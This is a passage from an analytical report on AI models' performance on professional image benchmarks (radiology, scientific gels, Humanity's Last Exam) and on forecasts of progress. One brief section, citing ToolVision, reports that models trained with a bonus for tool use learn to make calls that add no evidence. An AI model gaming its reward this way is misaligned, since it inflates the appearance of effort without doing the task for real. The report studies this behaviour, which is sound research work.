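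Unlike the other models, Gemini 3 Pro often failed even when given the findings. If such failures cost it about as many BI-RADS tasks in the second condition, it was right in roughly 86% of the rest (0.50 / 0.58), well above Claude Sonnet 4.6's 64%. This correction is rough but consistent with RadLE 2.0, where Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model. A single score for the whole task would not have shown how well it read the breast scans.

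*ClinEdge* (2026) covers a wider range of medicine with 32 difficult cases from real patients. Some are multiple-choice, but most require a written answer, which experts graded. Seven systems made 224 attempts and passed 47, or 21%. Microsoft's Copilot and the Indian model Sarvam 105B passed eight cases each, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and DeepSeek Vision passed five each. The difference between the best and the worst could easily be due to chance (P = 0.55). On the 11 multiple-choice cases, six of the seven systems got exactly two right, about what random guessing would achieve with four or five options.

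The paper's 95% interval for the overall pass rate, 16% to 27%, is probably too narrow as a guide to other cases. It treats the 224 attempts as independent, but they cover only 32 patients, and if one system fails a case, the others are likely to fail it too. The paper says a surgical trainee is expected to handle the material, but that isn't a measured human baseline, and real trainees might also fail many cases chosen for being unusual.

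### The image questions in Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test of this type, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), covers many subjects besides medicine. It comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The final version has 2,500 questions. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

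Only 14% of the exam's questions require an image, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). *Superminds Test* (2026) used only the text questions and counted 2,158 of them, which leaves 342 with an image. The share is higher in physics and related fields, where *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 50 of 228 questions (22%) were not text-only.

Many of the text questions are hard because very few people know the answer. One asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. A model's score on the exam therefore mainly measures knowledge and reasoning. As with professional exams that are mostly text, weak image reading barely lowers the total score. A model that got 50% of the text questions right but only 30% of the image questions would still score about 47% overall.

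Separate scores for the 342 image questions are hard to find, so it is unclear whether models do worse on them than on the text questions. In principle, anyone who has a model's overall score and its text-only score can work the image score out:

image score = (overall score − 0.863 × text score) / 0.137.

Here 0.863 and 0.137 are the shares of text and image questions. Because the calculation divides by 0.137, if the two scores come from separate runs and the overall score is one point too high by chance, the estimated image score will be about seven points too high. A reliable comparison would have to use the answers to individual questions from one run. Even then, the image and text questions differ in subject, as they do in professional exams.

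### Keeping only the questions that models fail

For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers tried each proposed question on leading models and automatically rejected it if a model answered correctly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that contributors made more than 70,000 submissions and that the models failed to answer about 13,000 of them correctly. Experts then reviewed those, and the organisers chose 2,500.

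This procedure makes the first scores low whatever the models' general ability. Suppose researchers write 1,000 questions, Model A answers 700 correctly, and the researchers build a test from the 300 it got wrong. Model B is as good as A but has different strengths, so it answers 100 of those 300 correctly and misses 100 that A got right. Model C, an improved version of A, answers the same 700 correctly and 100 of the 300.

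| Model | All 1,000 questions | The 300 that A failed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0% |
| B | 70% | 33% |
| C | 80% | 33% |

B is no better than A, and C is better by 10 points, not the 33 suggested by the published test. On that test, both seem to be enormous advances on A, and a reader who saw only the right-hand column could not tell B and C apart.

When Humanity's Last Exam launched, o1 had the highest score, at about 8%. SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026) gives 2.7% for GPT-4o and 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such scores are weak evidence of how far the models were behind experts, because any model that helped to screen the questions would start near zero by design. By 12 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached the best score, 48.4%. Some of that rise may come from the screening rather than from greater ability. Screening mostly distorts comparisons between the models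 used for it and later models. If neither of two later models helped choose the questions, a difference between them is real, though it will usually be larger on this test than on an ordinary set of questions.

Rejecting every question that models can answer also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. A model that solves such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question is kept. If 2% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong keys, nearly all of those 1,400 questions would have passed the screening and made up about 11% of the 13,000 that remained. Expert review should have caught many of them, and Scale AI removed more in early 2025 after paying members of the public to report errors.

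Some reference answers in Humanity's Last Exam were still wrong in 2026. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found that 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. All 99 were text questions that required several steps of reasoning, so the 16% error rate may not hold for other subjects or for questions with images. If it did, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 84%. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had already published a checked and revised version of the exam, *HLE-Verified*, in February.

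Radiologists chose the cases in RadLE's first version for their difficulty, without first checking which ones the models failed. Screening therefore cannot explain Gemini 3 Pro's large gain over GPT-5, which makes the gain better evidence of fast progress than a similar rise on Humanity's Last Exam. However, the cases are much harder than a hospital's usual mix, so a model would probably do better on routine scans. The subtitle of *ClinEdge* refers to cases "Where Frontier Multimodal Models Fail", which could describe either how the researchers chose the patients or what they found.

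A test can also be demanding when its questions are easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They chose prompts that a leading model would be surprising to fail, yet the top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. The prompts come in families of four similar ones. The same five models averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

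A drop of this size is not surprising. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The calculation also shows why the stricter measure matters for professional work, where a 3% error rate on easy tasks adds up over a day. Across all 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception. That share depends on how many of the prompts had pictures, but none of these failures can be explained by a lack of expert knowledge.

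## What longer reasoning and image tools add

A developer can raise a model's score on image questions without retraining it, either by letting it write more reasoning before it answers or by giving it tools. The tool is usually the ability to run code, which lets the model crop, enlarge and measure the image and look at the result. The best evidence on either method comes from running the same model with and without it.

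### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning helped most where models had been skipping steps. Qwen3-VL-8B failed printed maths problems when it answered with almost no working. In 2024, GPT-4o gained about 15 points on MMMU-Pro's business and engineering questions by writing out its reasoning.

Gains on other image tests have been uneven. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) has 102 tasks in which a model must learn a rule or procedure from pictures and apply it to a new one. VisualToolBench, which Guo, Tyagi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Seeing*, introduced, has 1,204 tasks on images whose important details are often hidden, rotated or badly framed. The table adds two results from earlier sections. Each row compares a model with itself:

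| Test | Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMCL-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 14.7% | 26.5% | +11.8 |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.5% | 75.1% | +3.6 |
| VisualToolBench | GPT-5 | 17.0% | 18.7% | +1.7 |
| RadLE | GPT-5 | 25% | 26% | +1 |
| VisualToolBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.6% | 6.2% | +0.6 |
| VisualToolBench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.0 |

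The largest gain is 12 extra tasks out of 102, so its size is uncertain. Reasoning plausibly helps most on MMCL-Bench because those tasks leave a lot to work out after the model has read the pictures. On RadLE, by contrast, models often missed abnormalities. The two Claude models' small gains on VisualToolBench are weaker evidence, since a model that fails about 95% of the tasks may be too weak for extra reasoning to help.

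### Three readings of one gel

A model with tools writes a short program, for example one that crops and enlarges part of the image. A separate computer runs the program and returns a number or a new picture. A new picture goes through the vision encoder, which gives the model new vectors for that part of the image. The model then either answers or writes another program. *ToolVision* (2026) calls this "thinking with images" and credits OpenAI's o3 with making it popular.

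Cropping or enlarging an image can make more of the encoder's output describe the part that matters, without changing the encoder. Cropping helps even if the encoder shrinks every image to a fixed size, as Gemma 3's does, but enlarging the whole image helps only if the encoder produces more vectors for larger images.

One example is *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built for the company Handshake AI. It has 161 questions about images that biotech scientists use at work, such as gels, cell counts and protein structures. Thirty-one specialists wrote and checked the questions, which have short open-ended answers rather than multiple choice. *VIALS-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the same questions to newer models with tools, and shows what some of those models did at each turn.

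One of the questions shows a gel in which an electric current has separated proteins by weight, with the heavier ones higher up. A "ladder" of proteins with known weights provides the scale. The task is to find spot 22, a faint spot marked by an arrow from its printed number, and give the range its weight falls in. The correct answer is 40–50 kilodaltons (kDa).

| Model | Method | Turns | Answer |
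|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Opened the image, made one copy at four times the size and read off the range | 6 | 40–50 kDa (correct) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Cropped the image, raised the contrast, measured the ladder and calculated the weight | 18 | 40–50 kDa (correct) |
| Grok 4.7 | Viewed images 20 times, with grids, thresholds and reference lines | 27 | 50–70 kDa (wrong) |

Claude's calculation relies on the fact that a protein's position on a gel changes roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its weight. If the ladder has bands at heights *y*₁ and *y*₂ with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂, a spot at height *y* between them has a weight *W* given by

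log W = log W₁ + (y − y₁) / (y₂ − y₁) × (log W₂ − log W₁).

Claude applied this to several points, measured in pixels from the top of the image. The centre of the printed "22" was at 159 (about 53 kDa), the tip of the arrow at 168.5 (49.7 kDa), and the centre of the spot at 172 (48.7 kDa). These figures put the 50 kDa line at about 168, so the label is nine pixels above the line and the spot is only four pixels below it, in an image 412 pixels wide.

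Grok placed the arrow's tip on its own 50 kDa line, within about a pixel of where Claude's figures put it. Its measurements were therefore good, but they were of the wrong feature. Its final answer cited the label and the line leading from it, and Artificial Analysis concludes that Grok took the range from these instead of from the spot. A sharper enlargement would have corrected that mistake only if it had led Grok to detect the spot.

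### The same models with and without tools

Lau, Udumulla and colleagues ran seven models on all 161 questions under two conditions. In the first, the model saw the image and replied once. In the second, it could run code on the image for as many turns as it needed. Some models used more than one harness. The scores are averages over three runs:

| Model | Harness | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Tokens used, compared with no tools |
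|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 20.9% | 64.2% | +43.3 | 28 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 24.4% | 65.8% | +41.4 | 139 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 24.4% | 64.2% | +39.8 | 182 times |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | OpenCode | 26.5% | 60.7% | +34.2 | 432 times |
| Grok 4.6 | OpenCode | 20.5% | 45.8% | +25.3 | 37 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 26.5% | 49.1% | +22.6 | 40 times |
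| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 26.5% | 40.4% | +13.9 | 11 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 21.5% | 35.2% | +13.7 | 285 times |
| GLM-4.6V | OpenCode | 10.8% | 7.0% | −3.7 | 10 times |

Four of the seven models more than doubled their scores with the same encoder and knowledge. That knowledge must already have included enough biology to answer the extra questions, but a single look at each image had not provided the necessary information. This is the best evidence that part of the gap on professional-image questions came from how the models processed the images.

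Models also differed more in their skill with tools than in unaided reading. The first six models scored within 6 points of each other without tools, but their scores spanned 31 points with tools, counting only each model's best harness. The choice of harness changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 9 points.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because the models also wrote far more when they had tools. The study did not include a control that allowed the same number of tokens without code. Longer reasoning alone added little on RadLE, though, so the tools probably produced most of the gain.

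Tools also raised the cost of an attempt by Claude Opus 5, from 6.5 cents without them to 92 cents with them in OpenCode. Lau, Udumulla and colleagues consider this a serious burden because a drug-screening project can produce hundreds of thousands of images. At these prices, 100,000 images would cost $92,000 with tools and $6,500 without. For a single image, the extra cost is small compared with the cost of an expert's time. The experts who checked the questions took 16 minutes on average, including the time to write a justification.

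The paper calls the gain from tools a "perception gap" and the remaining failures an "interpretation gap". The best score with tools was about 66%, so the interpretation gap would cover about a third of the questions. But code also helps with arithmetic, so some of the gain may be unrelated to perception. Some of the remaining failures may also be perceptual, as when Grok looked 20 times and still didn't use the spot.

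The paper's error analysis cannot show how much each cause contributes. It classified 83% to 93% of the errors each model made without tools as one of four kinds of image misreading, such as miscounting. But the language model that classified the errors was not given the images. Its instructions also defined a counting error as not knowing which objects to count under the scientific rule, which is a gap in knowledge.

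### Getting the same answer three times

Artificial Analysis ran each of the 161 tasks three times and gave credit only when all three answers were correct. It argues that scientists cannot rely on a result that changes between runs. These are some of the scores as of 6 November 2026:

| Model | Correct in all three runs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% |
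| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra is two tasks (103 against 101), far too small to rank them. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro is more informative, because both models solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once. Their results divide roughly like this:

| Model | Always correct | Correct once or twice | Never correct |
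|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12% | 25% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45% | 30% | 25% |

If a model had the same chance of success on every task, solving three quarters of the tasks at least once in three runs would imply a 37% chance per run, and the model would solve only 5% of tasks in all three runs (0.37³). Both models solved far more than 5% in all three runs because they solved some tasks reliably and failed others every time.

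If a model is right in only one or two of three runs, its answers disagree and the user knows to check them, but the user has no such sign when the model makes the same mistake all three times. The model's stated confidence may not help either. When Lau, Udumulla and colleagues asked models without tools to rate their own confidence, at most 30% of the answers that each model rated 4 or 5 out of 5 were correct.

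The strict rule makes the November scores look worse than the August ones. Kimi K3 scored 64.2% with tools in August and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 45% in November, but the August figure is an average over runs. From the division above, Kimi K3.1 Pro's average must be between about 55% and 65%, so most or all of the apparent decline comes from the change in scoring.

Without tools, every model in the August study scored below 17% under the strict rule. Both the models and their access to tools changed between those results and the 64% score, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of tools alone.

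### Why more tool calls don't mean better answers

Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol on VIALS-AA and scored one point higher. Across the models that Artificial Analysis tested, the more capable ones tended to make fewer calls. The cost per task ranged from 2 cents for GPT-6 Luna to $1.77 for Grok 4.7. GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 59%, cost 6 cents per task.

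Extra checks don't necessarily make answers worse. A model that reads an image accurately at first has less reason to check it, so weak reading could cause both the many tool calls and the errors.

Some tool calls, however, produce nothing useful. *ToolVision* counts a call as ineffective if it displays the same image unchanged or rotates it for no reason, and traces the problem to training. When training rewards only correct answers, the model learns to avoid tools because the code may fail. Adding a bonus for every correct answer that involved a tool teaches the model to call tools even when they add no evidence.

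Code can also partly replace vision. According to Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, another of its tests with the same harness gives a tool for viewing images only to models with native vision, meaning those that can take images as input. A model without native vision can still use code to run text recognition on an image file, read its colour values and search for edges. It could do Claude's gel calculation once it had the positions of the bands and the spot, but it would have to find a faint spot from numbers alone. A correct answer obtained this way is evidence that the model can program an image analysis, but it isn't evidence about a vision encoder.

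VisualToolBench is an earlier test of how models use tools. Its tasks cover science, medicine, finance, sport and general topics, and about half are multi-turn conversations. Models have six tools, including one for processing images, and may make up to 20 calls per task, though people usually needed fewer than five. A response passes only if it meets every criterion that the task's author marked as critical.

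GPT-5 with extended reasoning, the best model in 2025, passed 18.7% of the tasks (Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)* also gives a figure of 18.44%). OpenAI's o3 made more tool calls than GPT-5 (16,116 compared with 10,212) but passed only 13.7%.

Scale Labs also tested two models without tools. GPT-5's performance fell by 11–14%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's improved by 2.7%. It is unclear whether these are percentage points or proportions of the original score. If they refer to the pass rate, GPT-5 would have passed about 6% of tasks without tools if they are points, or about 16% if they are proportions. Either way, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not benefit from tools, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nearly 14 points from them on VIALS. The two tests differ too much to show that Google's models learned to use tools between those versions.

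Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 now has the highest score on the VisualToolBench leaderboard, at 44.8%, compared with 29.2% for GPT-5.4, 29.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 27.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. All of these models had tools, so the scores don't show how much the tools contributed. The organisers kept a task only if at least two of three leading models failed it, which made the first scores low by design.

### Errors that remain after a close look

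Even with tools, perception errors made up 70% to 82% of the mistakes of the three models analysed on VisualToolBench. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests models as assistants with 511 tools and images that arrive during a conversation, found that smaller models mostly failed at planning what to do, while stronger ones increasingly failed at reading images precisely. As models get better at choosing tools, misread images will naturally account for a larger share of their errors.

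Other mistakes come from not following the conventions of a scientific image. In one VIALS question, GPT-5.6 Sol had to name the most specific group containing two bacteria on an evolutionary tree. It chose a group that was too narrow because it went by how close the names were on the page instead of how the branches joined. The model was working without tools, but enlarging the tree would not have helped it know to follow the branches rather than the spacing of the names.

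Tools seem to help least when a question depends on a whole scene. Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test by Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian, has 522 questions about pictures and videos, such as whether a car will fit through a gap or who in a room has unspoken authority. People scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, according to iXBT's *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). Longer reasoning, at about 4,000 tokens per answer, did not raise scores and sometimes lowered them, and cropping the images had little effect. Scale Labs has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%, too close to GPT-6 Astra's score to rank one above the other.

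Cropping an image can make a protein spot easier to read, but judging whether a car fits through a gap requires considering the car, the gap and the camera angle together. A crop may remove things the model needs to compare.

Scale Labs attributes 94% of the errors on this test to vision and 5% to logic, and concludes that more reasoning cannot make up for limits in the models' visual architecture. The failed attempts to raise scores support the claim that more reasoning is not enough, but they do not establish that the architecture is the cause. A model could see everyone in the room clearly and still not know which postures signal authority. Testing whether the architecture causes the errors would require changing the encoder while keeping the rest of the model the same.

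## Forecasts and arguments about how soon the gaps will close

Since 2021, forecasters have made numerical, dated forecasts for AI benchmarks, so their accuracy can be checked. Forecasts about image tests are scarce, so the best guide to how far to trust such predictions is the record of forecasts about text tests.

### The forecasting record

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. They predicted the best scores models would reach by June 2022 on four benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, the set of competition problems from which MATH-500 is drawn. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the forecasters had expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the best models reached 50.3% and about 68%. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores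 to pass 50% until 2025.

The size of the forecasting error on MATH depended heavily on timing. The best score had been about 7% until the language model Minerva reached 50.3%, a result released on the day the forecasts were due to be checked. If it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A single model can produce most of a benchmark's progress, so the accuracy of any forecast for a particular date is sensitive to when such a model is released.

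The other two benchmarks were visual, and the forecasts for them were closer to the actual results. Models improved somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in short videos, and somewhat more slowly at classifying small pictures altered to fool them. Neither test required expert knowledge, so they are weak evidence about how models will do on radiology or engineering questions.

Some forecasters learned from the surprise. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt checked a new round of predictions for June 2023. His forecasts were slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU, and forecasts on the website Metaculus were about as accurate. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

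*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives later evidence of underestimation. In late 2025 the institute asked a panel to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

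A reader objected that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so the new model added only two to the number that models had collectively solved. With five right out of 15, its true accuracy on such problems could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%. The forecast for 2026 was too low by the agreed rule, but the result is weak evidence that five years of progress had happened in a few weeks.

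The Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. Expertise may not help much, since the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions, some of which were not about AI.

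A survey of 421 people by the AI Digest, a newsletter and website, produced more accurate forecasts. Its respondents followed AI closely, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 were nearly exact on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and fairly close on two other tests in the table below, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

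Among the benchmarks with several public forecasts, Humanity's Last Exam is the closest to an image test, although only 14% of its questions need an image. The forecasters were too optimistic. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted a commentator named Downing, who wrote that the exam "could be saturated within the next 12 months". A year later the best score was 48.4%.

The median forecast in Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) was 64.6% for the end of 2025, based on only 14 people. By November, the median had fallen to 50.1%, based on 60 people. The best score on the Center for AI Safety's list was still 38.3% at the start of February 2026. Metaculus may count scores that the Center leaves out, such as those from models with tools, so the forecasts could have been closer than this comparison suggests.

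| Forecasters and date | Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% |
| AI Digest survey, around the start of 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld (operating a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
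| AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Metaculus, March 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam, end of 2025 | 64.6% | about 38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |

Five of these eight forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was right. The forecast for Humanity's Last Exam was too high, so adjusting every forecast upwards because experts "always underestimate AI" would have made that one even worse.

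A newer forecast for the same exam is still open. On Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), forecasters gave a 45% chance that the best score would be between 55% and 65%, a 34% chance that it would be lower and a 21% chance that it would be higher. These figures are from the question's first days in February and probably reflect few people, because all seven answers had the same probability a day earlier. Forecasts for MMMU or MMMU-Pro are hard to find.

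### The "weakly general AI" question

Metaculus also runs a long-standing question about when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. An early text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four conditions for a single system:

- It reliably passes for human in a conversation test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize.
- It scores at least 90% on a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
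- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, the American college admission test, "using just images of the exam pages". Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- It learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has moved in both directions. In July 2025 it was 2 May 2027. By June 2026 it had slipped to 23 June 2028, and by 26 October 2026 it had moved almost ten months earlier, to 3 September 2027.

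These dates are weak evidence about image reading, because the system must meet all four conditions and the date depends on the one met last. The SAT pages are unlikely to be holding models back, since GPT-5.2 already lost at most about two points on clean printed text in early 2026. It is also hard to verify that a model trained on much of the web has stayed within the limit of ten SAT exams.

As of October 2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. They may disagree both about whether an existing system qualifies and about how fast AI will improve.

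### How long hard tests have lasted

Another measure of the pace is how long difficult tests last before models solve them. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that this used to take years and now takes months. It also cites advice from Ofir Press, a co-creator of the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models three times better than today's would still score zero.

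| Test | Form | Launch | Best score at or near launch | Later result | Time from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Images | Nov 2023 | 59% | Passed the middle human score by Aug 2025 | 21 months |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | Images | Sep 2024 | 64.7% | Passed the middle of the human range in Nov 2025 and the top in Jun 2026 | 14 and 21 months |
| BabyVision | Images | Jan 2026 | 49.7% | 85.6% with code tools, still below adults | Not yet reached |
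| ARC-AGI-2 | Coloured grids, usually given to models as text | Mar 2025 | Low | Probably above 90% by Oct 2026 | About 19 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Text | Jul 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% in Sep 2026, saturated | 14 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 86% text | Jan 2025 | About 8% | 48.4% in Feb 2026 | More than 13 months |

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The entry for its later result is inferred from Metaculus forecasts. In late October, forecasters there expected the best score before 2027 to be 96.5%, with a middle range of 94.4% to 98.3%. Such a narrow range, so close to the deadline, suggests that a model had already scored in the nineties. Although the puzzles look visual, a grid of colours, unlike an X-ray, converts perfectly into a grid of numbers.

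Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part, rose from about 5% to saturation in 14 months. Epoch AI corrected the problem set during that time, so the first and last scores come from slightly different problems. On these figures, progress was slower on the image test MMMU-Pro, where models started with almost two thirds of the answers right but took 21 months to pass the top of the human range.

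Two of the comparisons are unclear or suggest that images do not slow progress. Humanity's Last Exam is mostly text, and models still solved less than half of it after 13 months. By then, models had almost reached the middle of the human range on MMMU-Pro. On BabyVision, a model came within 9 points of adults less than a year after the test was released. A test's age matters too, since Akhtar and colleagues found that older benchmarks were more often saturated. A handful of tests with different starting points and endpoints cannot show whether images slow progress in general.

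Researchers also write harder tests once models do well on the old ones. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper, justifies the exam by noting that models already scored above 90% on MMLU. A newer test that lasts longer may therefore simply be harder.

### An extrapolation for radiology

RadLE, the test of 50 difficult scans without patient histories, is a simple case for extrapolation. GPT-5 scored 30% on 12 August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on 20 November, 100 days later. The certified radiologists scored 83%.

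A straight line through the percentages would eventually pass 100%, which is impossible. Log-odds avoid this problem. For a score *p*, written as a fraction,

L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Each further step of 1 takes the score to about 73%, 88% and 95%, so the same step adds fewer points as the score approaches 100%. For RadLE:

- L(0.30) = −0.85
- L(0.51) = 0.04
- L(0.83) = 1.59

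The models gained 0.89 in 100 days and needed another 1.55 to match the radiologists. At the same pace, that would take about 174 days (1.55 / 0.89 × 100) from Gemini 3 Pro's test, so the best model would match them in mid-May 2026.

The calculated date is much less certain than it appears. For a score of *p* on *n* cases, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly 1 / √(np(1 − p)), which is 0.31 for GPT-5 and 0.28 for Gemini 3 Pro. The standard error of the gain is then √(0.31² + 0.28²), or 0.42. The 95% range for the gain is 0.07 to 1.71, so the true pace could be anywhere from one-thirteenth of the estimate to nearly twice the estimate.

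| Assumption | Date at which a model reaches the radiologists |
|---|---|
| Scores as reported | May 2026 |
| Gain at the top of its 95% range | February 2026 |
| Gain at the bottom of its 95% range | March 2032 |
| Radiologists' true score is 75%, the bottom of their range | March 2026 |
| Radiologists' true score is 90%, the top of their range | July 2026 |
| API scores at high reasoning effort (26% and 57%) | February 2026 |
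| Google's models only | December 2026 |

The 2032 date is probably too pessimistic. The formula treats the two scores as independent, but both models were tested on the same cases, so the comparison between them is more precise than the formula implies. The two API scores are also far enough apart to show that the improvement was real.

The forecast also depends on which models are compared. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro come from different companies, so part of the 100-day gain may be a difference between OpenAI and Google that already existed in August. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 29%, came out in March 2025. If the line is drawn from that release to Gemini 3 Pro's, the same improvement took about eight months, and the radiologists' score is another 13 months away.

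The results of RadLE 2.0 in July 2026 do not provide a check, because the team had changed the test. The Decoder reports the scores as confidence-weighted points, which cannot be converted into a percentage of correct diagnoses.

Gemini 3 Pro nearly tied with the radiologists in raw accuracy, but this does not confirm the May forecast either, because the same model had been far behind them on the first version. A fair check would be to test a newer model on the original 50 cases, which the team has kept private.

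Log-odds can also be used to compare the pace of progress on different tests. Between July 2025 and September 2026, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by 6.6 in log-odds. Over the same period, the best score on Vals AI's version of MMMU-Pro rose from 81.3% to 90.6%, or 0.8 in log-odds. If label errors cap MMMU-Pro scores at 93.5%, the rise measured against that ceiling is about 1.5, still less than a quarter of the gain in maths. This supports the view that progress has been slower on image tests, though developers may simply have worked harder on maths.

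### Arguments for quick closing

After testing Gemini 3 Pro, Datta and colleagues wrote that progress in radiology was "happening faster than many of us expected". Morton's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* also reports fast gains, in a study by Benjamin Hou and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health that used teaching cases from the Radiological Society of North America. After a year of improvement, the best model was on a par with expert radiologists.

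Progress on one test may not carry over to another in the same field, which is the best reply to the argument from past speed. On 12 August 2025, the day Hou's study appeared, the RadLE team gave its cases to GPT-5, which scored 53 points below the radiologists. On the American radiology exam, scores on both text and image questions had risen, but the gap between them had barely narrowed.

Others expect image reading to benefit from progress in text. Lau, Nguyen and Low found that Qwen3-VL-8B could already solve maths problems given as text that it failed when they were given as images, and that training on images let it use that ability. If this holds widely, each improvement in text reasoning will raise image scores with little extra work. But reasoning helps only with what the model has perceived, and longer reasoning hardly helped GPT-5 on RadLE. The argument is therefore stronger for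 circuit diagrams and accounts than for faint abnormalities on a scan.

Another optimistic argument is based on tools, which more than doubled some models' scores on the scientific images of VIALS. A sceptic can accept this result and still doubt that it will be repeated, because the gain from introducing tools comes only once. Further gains must come from better use of the tools or better vision. Cropping had little effect in Scale Labs' experiments with whole scenes, which suggests that tools will not help at all with some questions.

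The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for reading X-rays and other scans, argues for specialised training. It describes mock versions of the FRCR, the British exam for radiologists. The newer format has 16 sheets with 25 abnormal X-rays each. A language model graded every answer from 0 to 5, for a maximum of 125 points per sheet. The report estimates the pass mark with the Angoff method, in which the examiner judges how well a barely competent candidate would do on each question.

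None of the general-purpose models passed any of these sheets, or any of the 70 in the exam's older format. The developers attribute their own model's advantage to training specifically on radiology. If they are right, a company can fix a known weakness quickly once it collects the right data.

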